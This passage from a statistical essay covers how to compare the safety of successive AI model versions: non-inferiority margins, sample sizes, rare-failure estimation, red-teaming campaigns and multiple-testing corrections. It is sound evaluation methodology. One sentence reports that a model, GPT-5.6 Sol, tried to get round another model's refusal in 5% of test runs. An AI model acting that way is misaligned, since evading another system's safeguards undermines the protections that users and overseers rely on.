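3. Conclude that the versions are equivalent only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

Running the two one-sided tests at the 5% level gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and +M. The researchers don't need a stricter significance level for running two tests, because both must succeed.

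Equivalence suits a compressed copy of a model, which should behave like the original. For an ordinary safety update, a fall in the harm rate is welcome unless it comes from refusing harmless requests. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) handle this kind of trade-off for diagnostic software by accepting an update if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one.

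Fable 5.1's results on single requests show why the margin matters under this criterion. On the bare interface, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests, compared with 0.03% for Mythos 5, but its harm rate was 5.33%, compared with 2.91%. It did better on refusals, so the update would be acceptable provided the margin for harm was comfortably above 2.4 points.

### How large a margin

*The Non-Inferiority Margin*, a teaching page on trial design, calls the margin "a clinical and ethical judgment" that the regulator must accept before the trial begins. Researchers first use past trials to estimate how much better the standard treatment is than a placebo. This estimate sets a limit, M1, because a new drug that loses all of that benefit may be no better than a placebo. They then choose a smaller limit, M2, by deciding how much of the benefit patients must keep. If the standard drug cures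 80% of patients and a placebo cures 60%, M1 is 20 percentage points, and preserving half the benefit makes M2 10 points.

M2 has long been controversial. In its review of a 2010 draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) called the choice of M2 "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood" and proposed that meeting M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the FDA's final version did not provide a new definition. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) would replace its older guideline on choosing the margin.

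AI developers can therefore take a procedure from drug trials, but not a number to use in it. The FDA's guidance covers showing that a drug works, and Kopetskie (2017), in *FDA Guidance On Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials To Establish Effectiveness*, notes that the guidance contains no recommendations for using the non-inferiority design to evaluate a drug's safety.

M1 is also a poor basis for setting the margin in an AI safety test. The closest equivalent to a placebo is a "helpful-only" model, a version without safeguards that Anthropic uses in some tests. If such a model gave harmful answers to 90% of requests and the incumbent to 3%, M1 would be 87 percentage points. A margin that preserved half the benefit of safety training would still let the rate of harmful answers rise by more than 43 points, which nobody would accept. The margin has to come from a judgement about how much additional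 harm is tolerable.

A decision-maker can make that judgement explicit by writing the margin as M = B/(N × c), where N is the number of requests of a given kind per month, c is the harm from one bad answer on some common scale, and B is the most additional harm per month that the decision-maker will accept. Suppose B is 1,000 units. If there are a million requests a month and a bad answer does one unit of harm, the margin is 0.1 points. If a bad answer does 100 units of harm instead, the margin falls to 0.001 points. If there are only 10,000 such requests a month, the margin is 0.1 points again.

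The margin should therefore depend on how severe the harm is and how often the situation arises. With a single margin for the average over all topics, a candidate that gives more help with weapons could still pass because it is less rude. Zhang and colleagues instead set a tolerance for each group of items beforehand and release the candidate only if it passes in every group. For the most severe harms, however, a defensible margin may be so small that no practical test could confirm that the candidate is within it.

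The developer should not choose the margin alone, because people outside the company bear much of the harm in B. Developers know the traffic and can estimate N, but specialists in each kind of harm can better estimate c. An outside body could approve B before the tests begin, as a drug regulator approves a margin.

### Small losses over many releases

A well-chosen margin can still let safety decline over several releases if the developer compares each version only with the last. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and each new version's true harm rate is half a point higher than its predecessor's. With a standard error of 0.2 points, each version has about an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority rule. After six such releases, a harm rate of 3% has become 6%, although no single increase exceeded the margin. A larger test does not prevent this, because greater precision makes a slightly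 worse version more likely to pass.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng and colleagues simulated it for diagnostic software, with a margin of 5 points on both sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the simulated manufacturer alternated which measure got worse. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. When the rule required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, it approved only about one update on average, and both measures stayed at about 78%.

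Comparing updates only with the original version also held the decline to about one point in that simulation, but it failed in another, where the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten-round declines and recoveries. This rule approved 42 updates on average and finished at about 75% on both measures, because updates could lose the earlier gains and still be approved. The rule that compared updates with every approved version finished at 80%.

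Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference, keeping a running budget of accepted losses, or defining a target for the whole sequence of releases. Some developers of small models already use a version of this. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains a small language model and blocks a release if accuracy drops by more than 5 points on the test set of any earlier release. A skipped check counts as a failure, which is a sensible default. However, the 5-point limit appears to be a point-estimate rule, applied to the measured accuracy. Losses can also still add up if the developer measures the drop from the current version rather than from the best earlier one.

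Anthropic's child-safety results show how hard it is to see such a trend from one release to the next. In Anthropic's September test, Mythos 5 (released in June 2026) scored 89%, Opus 5 (July) scored 86% and Fable 5.1 (September) scored 84%. The drops of 3 and 2 points are each well within the noise, and so is the total drop of 5. The pattern may be chance, and the models are not strictly successive replacements because Opus 5 belongs to a different product line. Anthropic could test for drift directly because it re-runs older models on its current tests. But an old model is not necessarily a good standard, since Anthropic had already noted room for improvement in some areas of child safety in June.

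### When a strict rule keeps the worse model

The non-inferiority rule protects users from a bad candidate by keeping the incumbent whenever the evidence is weak. But keeping the incumbent can leave users with the less safe model. In the table above, with a standard error of 10 points, the rule rejects an unchanged candidate 87% of the time. It would also reject many candidates that are moderately better.

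Zhang and colleagues had this problem with small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained the incumbents further on all ten digits and blended the old and new weights to make candidates. The rule rejected every candidate, although the candidates averaged 95.4% to 95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the incumbents. The margin was 3 points for each digit, but the final test had only 35 to 37 examples of each.

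The test used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a bound that is valid for any scores within a known range but often very wide. With 36 examples and a 5% error rate, it subtracts about 41 points from the measured improvement. A candidate would have had to improve by 38 points on every digit to pass, so even a perfect classifier would have failed. The ordinary paired calculation is less conservative, but if two of the 36 verdicts changed in opposite directions, its upper bound on the regression would be about 6.5 points, more than twice the margin.

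Keeping the incumbent can be especially harmful when the candidate is much safer in other respects, as Astra was in OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks. If OpenAI had required proof of non-inferiority in every category, it might have blocked Astra and left users with Sol because it had too few image requests about hate. The incumbent can also become riskier while the developer collects more data, as attackers find new ways around its safeguards.

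Defenders of a strict rule can reply that the developer controls how much data it collects, and that putting the burden of proof on the candidate gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger test. This reply is persuasive for common failures, but for rare ones even a large budget may not produce enough evidence, and the rule then favours whichever version came first.

### Weighing the costs directly

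A Bayesian decision analysis avoids a fixed burden of proof. Before the test, the analyst chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true difference between the versions, and then updates it with the results. The decision-maker then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible beforehand, the child-safety result gives a 90% probability that Fable 5.1 is worse than Mythos 5 in these conversations. An analyst who expects updates to change this rate only slightly might use a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected worsening then shrinks from 5 points to 1.8, and the probability that Fable 5.1 is worse falls to 77%. Either probability is more useful to a decision-maker than "within the margin of error", but the difference between them shows how much the answer can depend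 on the prior.

Suppose that releasing a worse model causes a loss of *a* and holding back an acceptable one causes a loss of *b*. Releasing has the lower expected loss if the probability that the candidate is worse is below b/(a + b). If that probability is 90%, Anthropic would be right to release Fable 5.1 on this evidence alone only if *b* were more than about nine times *a*. If it is 77%, *b* would have to be a little over three times *a*.

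The same calculation shows what each release rule implies about the relative harm of a bad release and a wrongful delay. With a flat prior, the non-inferiority rule allows release when the probability of an unacceptable worsening is 5% or less. That is the best policy if a bad release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful delay. The no-detected-harm rule allows release unless that probability is above 95%. That makes sense only if a wrongful delay is 19 times as bad as a bad release, a ratio that a developer would probably struggle to defend in public for any safety test.

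If the total harm is proportional to the number of harmful answers, rather than fixed, only the expected difference between the versions matters. With a flat prior, the best policy is then the point-estimate rule with a margin of M = B/(N × c), where B now stands for the release's other benefits. Under this policy, noise alone is no reason to keep the incumbent, though it may justify running more tests before deciding. A stricter rule is justified when the harm grows faster than the number of failures or the developer cannot easily undo the release.

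Feng and colleagues similarly judge approval rules by cumulative utility, the average performance over time of whichever version is in service. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept retraining its software on more data, so updates usually helped. Approving every update gave an average specificity of 93%, compared with 86% for checking against all earlier versions and 69% for never updating. But in the simulation of gradual decline, approving every update eventually produced a useless classifier. A developer therefore needs a realistic view of how often its updates make things worse, and a prior should contain this information.

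The main objection to decision analysis is that a developer can choose a prior and a loss function that favour release. Choosing a margin involves the same judgements less visibly, so the objection is a reason for outsiders to scrutinise both methods, not to prefer the margin.

### Declaring in advance what an update will change

A developer that releases a narrow update, such as a correction to a model's medical answers, may want to show that nothing else changed. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, published in November, propose a declared change envelope. Before training, the developer specifies the set of inputs on which it intends the model's behaviour to change. It publishes a hash of the specification, a short code that reveals nothing but lets outsiders check later that the developer did not alter it. (A developer could commit to a non-inferiority margin in the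 same way.)

After training, the developer runs both versions on ordinary traffic outside the envelope and measures the proportion of decisions that differ, which Usama and Qadir call leakage. The procedure certifies that leakage is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, and has at most a stated probability of certifying an update that exceeds it. The method needs no grader, because it only checks whether the two decisions match. The FDA already accepts a similar plan, in which manufacturers of medical devices specify future modifications in advance.

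Most of the updates they tested changed many decisions outside the intended subject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to file science and technology news under business, and 90% of the decisions that changed were outside news classification. The training examples always listed the two categories in the same positions, so the model had learned to prefer one answer letter over another. A medical update to the same model changed 9.9% of decisions on other subjects and raised accuracy on those subjects by 1.1 points. A comparison of average accuracy would not have shown how many decisions changed, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out.

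When Usama and Qadir also trained the new version to match the old one's answers on a sample of unlabelled prompts, leakage fell from 21.8% to 1.6% for the news update and from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical one. Two one-sided tests, with half of the original effect as the margin, showed that the news update kept its intended effect. Most of the updates trained this way could receive a 5% certificate, typically after a few hundred to a few thousand inputs.

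Leakage also limits how much the harm rate can rise. If at most 5% of a model's decisions to accept or refuse requests change, the share it wrongly accepts can rise by at most 5 percentage points. That is a very generous margin for a model with a harm rate of 3%. Much tighter limits are not yet practical, because grouping the inputs differently changed 0.4% to 1.2% of the same model's multiple-choice answers.

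Open-ended conversation is harder still. Even with the model unchanged, regrouping the inputs altered the substance of 11% to 21% of chat responses, and no update received a certificate for chat. An average can also hide a concentrated failure. One update that inserted false facts changed only 5.3% of decisions outside its envelope, but about 90% of those on closely related questions. Usama and Qadir warn that "certified" does not mean "safe" and recommend separate certificates for important groups of inputs.

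The limits certified for successive updates can be added to bound the total drift outside all the declared envelopes. After four ordinary updates, one model had changed 19% of its decisions outside the envelopes, compared with 4.3% when each update also trained the model to match its predecessor. But the guaranteed limit grows with every release. At 5% per update, it reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer rules out any amount of drift.

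The method is best suited to small corrections between major releases. Astra was meant to differ from Sol in almost everything it does, so an accurate envelope would have covered most of its traffic and left little to certify.

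## How large a test must be, and what happens when harm is rare

Under the non-inferiority rule, a developer with too few test items usually keeps the incumbent, even when the candidate is just as safe. Before the test, the developer can calculate how many items it needs to avoid this. That number depends heavily on the harm rate, and for very rare harms it can exceed what any developer could realistically run.

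### Calculating the number of items

Suppose each version answers n independent items. Let p_A be the incumbent's true harm rate, p_B the candidate's, and δ = p_B − p_A the true rise. The estimated difference has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) in an unpaired analysis. The developer accepts a chance α of a false positive and a chance β of a miss, so power is 1 − β. Let z_α be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. This value is 1.645 for a probability of 5% and 0.842 for 20%.

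The number of items needed to detect a worsening of δ follows in three steps:

1. A one-sided test indicates a worsening if the estimated difference is more than z_α standard errors above zero.
2. The estimates are centred on δ. For a share 1 − β of them to pass the cut-off, δ must lie z_β standard errors above it.
3. Therefore δ = (z_α + z_β) × σ/√n, which rearranges to n = (z_α + z_β)² × σ²/δ².

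Miller gives the two-sided version, which replaces z_α with z_(α/2). For non-inferiority, the estimate has to fall at least z_α standard errors below the margin M, so the distance that matters is M − δ instead of δ:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × σ²/(M − δ)².

In Anthropic's child-safety conversations, Claude Mythos 5 behaved appropriately 89% of the time, which is a harm rate of 11%. Suppose Anthropic had set a margin of 2 points and wanted 80% power at a one-sided 5% level. For a candidate with the same harm rate, σ² is 0.196 and n is 6.18 × 0.196/0.0004, or about 3,000 conversations per version. Anthropic's ± values imply that it used about 150. With that many, the margin would have to be about 9 points to give a candidate as safe as the incumbent an 80% chance of passing.

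The requirement also depends on how safe the candidate really is, which the developer has to guess:

| Candidate's true harm rate | Conversations per version, 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| 10% (1 point better) | 1,290 |
| 11% (unchanged) | 3,030 |
| 11.5% (half a point worse) | 5,490 |
| 12% (1 point worse) | 12,600 |

A developer can reduce σ² by running each item several times. Miller's general formula for a paired analysis is σ² = ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B, where ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two versions' underlying harm probabilities, and W (run-to-run variance) and K (answers per item) are as before. In the earlier example, 40 of 400 items were dangerous and the harm rate rose from 3.0% to 4.5%. Detecting that rise with 80% power at the one-sided 5% level would take about 1,310 items with one answer each, or about 180 with ten answers each.

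These numbers assume independent items, so a developer with clustered items should multiply them by the design effect. The developer can estimate the effect of clustering before running the test. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that a model's score on sets of 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100. Pilot data on other questions predicted a ratio of 3.49 between the two designs, and the ratio on the held-out questions was 3.52. A developer could use results from its last release as pilot data.

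Acting on small differences without this planning leads to many mistakes. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used conventional classifiers and clinical prediction models to test the rule of accepting every update with a higher validation score. Among accepted updates with a measured gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were no better on new data. Some of these errors arose because the rule used the same data to choose the update and to judge it.

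### An audit of eight safety suites

Kaur's July 2026 audit, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this kind of calculation to eight public evaluation suites. Kaur assumed harm rates of 1% for the old model and 0.5% for the new one, simulated 8,000 comparisons at each suite's size, and counted how often a test at the 5% significance level detected the improvement.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
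|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |
| Size needed for 80% power | 3,679 | 80% |

The last row follows from the formula above, with σ² = 0.0149 and δ = 0.005. A two-sided test would need 4,670 prompts per version. When harm is rare, the number of prompts needed to detect a halving of the harm rate is roughly 37 divided by the old rate, so at 0.1% it is about 37,000. If the old rate were 8% instead, four of the eight suites would have adequate power.

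The audit's calculation uses only the number of prompts in each suite, so it does not assess the suites' quality. XSTest, which has the lowest power, uses 250 safe requests to check for unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench, which has the highest, uses multiple-choice questions, so neither measures harmful answers. AdvBench and HarmBench are better guides to the problem because they contain harmful requests, and a test using either one would miss a halving of the harm rate more than three quarters of the time.

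Kaur distinguishes comparing two models from bounding the harm rate of one. If a model's harm rate is 1%, the chance of no harmful answers in 299 independent prompts is just under 5%, so a test of that size with no harmful answers is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% between versions takes about twelve times as many prompts for each version. But a 299-prompt test is likely to establish the bound only if the model is much safer than the bound. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would give at least one harmful answer about 78% of the time. To have an 80% chance of giving none, it would need a true rate below about 0.075%.

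Kaur treats prompts as independent in the calculations but acknowledges that many suites reuse templates. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the required number of prompts would rise from 3,679 to about 7,000.

### How much pairing can save

The same calculation works for paired data with a different σ². If b and c are now the shares of items, not the counts, on which only the candidate or only the incumbent fails, then σ² = b + c − δ². This is equivalent to the formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the possible savings depend on how far the failures overlap:

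| Candidate's failures | Only the incumbent fails | Only the candidate fails | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among the incumbent's | 0.5% | 0% | 1,230 |
| Half among the incumbent's | 0.75% | 0.25% | 2,470 |
| Unrelated to the incumbent's | 0.995% | 0.495% | 3,680 |

The figure of 1,230 is slightly too low because it relies on the normal approximation. Even if every disagreement favours the candidate, the exact one-sided McNemar test needs at least five of them, because five coin tosses all come up heads with probability 1/32. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least five, the developer needs enough prompts to expect 6.7, which is about 1,340 prompts. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, pairing only saves the developer from writing a second set of prompts.

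Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4, with a median of 2.15. These comparisons measured accuracy, and rare failures may overlap less between versions. A developer planning a safety test should estimate the overlap from earlier pairs of versions rather than assume the best case.

Kotawala also warns against taking the sample size from some standard calculators, including G*Power, and multiplying it by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the models' results. This gives about half the number of questions needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

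### When a test finds no harm

If a version gives no harmful answers in a test, the usual standard error is zero and the 95% interval has no width, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. If it gives only a few, the interval can extend below zero, which is impossible for a harm rate. Both problems arise because the normal approximation assumes a symmetrical spread around the estimate, while an estimate near 0% can be far too low but not far too high. The same problems occur when the rate of harmless answers is near 100%.

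A better bound is the harm rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of producing no harmful answers. If each answer independently has probability p of being harmful, the chance of no harmful answers in n is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 520 answers with none harmful, the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. After 2,100, it is 0.14%.

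Readers can't work out this bound from a "100%" reported without an interval or a count. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in every child-safety conversation on claude.ai. If that test was also equivalent to about 150 independent conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round another model's refusal in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. The upper bound for Astra would be 3%, not far below Sol's rate, if the test had 100 runs, and 0.3% if it had 1,000.

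How much a clean result should change a developer's mind depends on the harm rates being compared. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one harm rate divided by its probability under another. Suppose a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, it falls only to about 43%.

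For the most serious harms, even a very large clean test may be too weak. The margin in an earlier example was 0.001 percentage points, or one extra harmful answer per 100,000 requests. To show that the candidate's whole harm rate is below that margin, the developer would need about 300,000 clean independent answers. Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an illustrative feasible limit. Suppose a model has one of two possible harm rates, and the higher is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot even halve the odds that the model has the higher rate. Kaur concludes that for such harms developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence, which seems right unless they can make the failures more common in testing.

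### Intervals for small counts

Three kinds of interval avoid the collapse at zero:

- **Exact (Clopper–Pearson):** includes every harm rate that would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one with a probability above 2.5% in either direction.
- **Wilson:** uses the standard error implied by each possible harm rate, not by the observed rate p̂. Its limits are (p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.
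- **Bayesian:** starts from a prior, usually a flat one over rates from 0% to 100%. After k harmful answers, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval contains its middle 95%.

The table compares them for a test of 400 items:

| Harmful answers | Normal | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.92% | 0% to 0.95% | 0.01% to 0.92% |
| 1 | −0.2% to 0.7% | 0.01% to 1.4% | 0.04% to 1.4% | 0.06% to 1.4% |
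| 12 | 1.3% to 4.7% | 1.6% to 5.2% | 1.7% to 5.2% | 1.7% to 5.2% |

The upper limits for a clean test exceed the rule of three's 0.75% because these intervals are two-sided. Which of the three alternatives you use matters much less than avoiding the normal interval, whose upper limit is too low in every row.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these methods on simulated evaluations. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on that approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also did poorly. They cannot help when a test finds no harmful answers, because resampling harmless answers never produces a harmful one. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%, while exact intervals were wider than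 necessary.

The figure of 92.5% understates the problem for safety tests. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so most were far from either extreme. With a true harm rate of 1% and 100 items, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests find no harm.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for general use. For a severe harm, the exact interval has the advantage of containing the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. It may be wider than necessary, but that is less dangerous than being too narrow. The Bayesian interval depends on its prior when there are few failures. After 400 answers without a failure, a flat prior still gives an expected harm rate of 0.25%, which is far too high for a failure that specialists expect once in a million requests.

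If both versions give no harmful answers on 400 items, the normal interval for the difference contains only zero. A Bayesian calculation with separate flat priors gives an interval of −0.75 to +0.75 percentage points. The new version could therefore be worse by much more than the margin, even when both versions score perfectly.

Computing any of these intervals requires the counts. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four prompts out of 328, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so this rate is the share of prompts that produced a flagged response, not the share of responses that were harmful.

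### Grading only the disagreements

Human grading is often the most expensive part of a test, and a developer can avoid much of it when two versions usually give the same output. If identical outputs always get the same loss, the loss differential is zero wherever the versions agree, so graders only need to look at the prompts where the outputs differ. As with leakage, the harm rate can't change by more than the disagreement rate.

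*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this into a two-stage procedure. The developer runs both versions on ungraded traffic and accepts the candidate immediately if the disagreement rate is reliably below the margin. Otherwise, people grade a random sample of the disagreements. With a margin of 1 point, 56% of the tests on acceptable updates needed no grading. Among acceptable updates with disagreement rates above about 1%, the median number of grades was 327, compared with 2,906 for grading a random sample of all traffic.

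The method reduces the number of outputs that must be graded but not the number of model runs, so the developer still needs a large supply of prompts. It also requires outputs that can match exactly. Balachandran tested 715 pairs of conventional classifiers and 70 pairs of small language models trained to classify text, and excluded open-ended answers that a grader must judge. Two chatbot versions rarely write the same paragraph, so nearly every answer would count as a disagreement. Usama and Qadir note that even when the outputs are simple decisions, a useful update is meant to change some of them, so a developer cannot certify the update by showing that the overall disagreement rate is low.

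Choosing which answers to grade is much less effective when the choice isn't limited to answers on which the versions disagree. On 29 acceptable updates with higher disagreement rates, Balachandran selected answers from all traffic by how suspicious a model rated them. This reduced the median number of grades only from 2,098 to about 1,950, whereas grading only disagreements reduced it to 70.

### Severity scores and harder items

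Converting severity scores to yes or no can also reduce a test's power. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used a grader with five levels from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The sample-size formula works equally well with the original scores, if σ² is the sum of the two versions' score variances and δ is the difference between their average scores.

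Suppose the incumbent's answers score 0.25 on 4% of items, 0.5 on 2%, 0.75 on 0.5%, 1 on 0.5%, and 0 on the rest. Its harm rate is 1% under the 0.75 cut-off. If the candidate doubles the frequency of every non-zero score, an unpaired yes-or-no test needs about 1,820 items per version for 80% power, while a test on the scores needs only about 310. If the candidate doubles only the two highest levels, the test on the scores needs about 2,920, because the mild failures add noise but no longer help distinguish the versions. Severity scores therefore reduce the number of items needed only if mild and severe failures tend to rise together. The developer also has to justify the scale, since four answers scored 0.25 count as much as one scored 1.

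A developer can also choose prompts that cause more failures. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% takes about 340 prompts per version, less than a tenth of the number needed to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. OpenAI's main benchmark of difficult cases needs fewer prompts for this reason, but the developer has to assume that the failure rate on ordinary prompts changes in the same direction as the rate on difficult ones.

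Difficult prompts help to tell safe models from unsafe ones only if they defeat the two at different rates. Kaur makes this point about red-teaming campaigns, in which people or programs search for harmful answers. In an invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful answer, when the question is whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both, its failure is no evidence of safety. The developer must first try the method on reference models whose safety is already known to find out which case applies. If each attempt in a campaign builds on the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

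### Estimating rare failures

A version may refuse a prompt almost every time and still give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When they took the model's most likely word at each step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

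Researchers have used importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this altered version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered version therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

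The method requires a grader that rarely makes mistakes and access to the model's weights, which the developer has but outside testers may not. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model instead of building an altered one, and periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to become harmful. Both methods estimate how often a failure occurs, which a search for jailbreaks does not. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

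Importance sampling makes the estimate for each prompt more precise but doesn't add new prompts, and small changes in a prompt can greatly change the estimate. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that the Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. An ordinary rewording raised the estimate to 19%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by extrapolating from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They estimate each prompt's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour and convert it to the score −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high, and extend the line to rarer prompts.

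For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 100,000 will have a failure probability of about 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict a serious weakness from 1,000 test prompts even though none of them had a failure probability above one in 10,000.

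Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues' estimates could replace this proxy.

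The extrapolation depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set can change the forecast substantially. It also assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and attackers can violate that assumption by adapting to the model. For comparing versions, the main weakness is imprecision. An error of up to a factor of ten is acceptable when warning that a rare harm will probably appear after release, but too large to show whether an update has doubled or halved the risk. Some of that error might cancel if both versions faced the same prompts, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

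## Many tests, many candidates and repeated looks

The sample sizes above apply to a single comparison between two finished versions. Before a release, a developer usually makes many comparisons, and each is another chance to mistake noise for a real difference.

A safety suite covers many categories of harm, such as the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's test of single requests. If a candidate is exactly as safe as the incumbent in all 16, and the results are independent, one-sided tests at the 5% level will still show at least one area as worse 56% of the time.

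Training also produces many checkpoints, and the developer picks a candidate from them. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all exactly as safe as the incumbent. The chance that at least one looks significantly safer is 64% if the comparisons are independent. The chance is about 34% if the comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible because they all use the same results for the incumbent.

Engineers may also run the same items repeatedly during training and change the model in response. There is no simple formula for the resulting error rate, because it depends on how the engineers react to each result.

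### Error rates for a group of tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a group of tests. The false discovery rate is a less strict measure, the expected share of false findings among all findings. A developer that keeps it at 5% accepts that about one finding in 20 will be wrong.

For a group of m tests, there are three common corrections:

- **Bonferroni:** count a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/m.
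- **Holm:** sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stop at the first one that fails.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg:** sort the p-values and find the largest k for which the k-th is no more than 0.05 × k/m. Count the k smallest as significant.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5% no matter how the tests depend on one another. Holm detects every difference that Bonferroni detects, and sometimes more. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence.

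Suppose a developer tests eight categories and gets the five p-values below, plus three above 0.1. The p-values are invented.

| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 0.018 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 0.040 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |

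Without correction, the developer would report five significant differences. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared every pair, which takes six tests. Over 2,000 repetitions, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19.2% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. Six independent tests would have given 26.5%, but these six overlapped because each model appeared in three of them. A single overall test of whether any of the four models differed gave a false positive 5.2% of the time.

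Corrections also change conclusions about real models. Among the six small models that Mandujano Reyes compared, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards. One of those three was borderline, as a mixed-effects model gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033.

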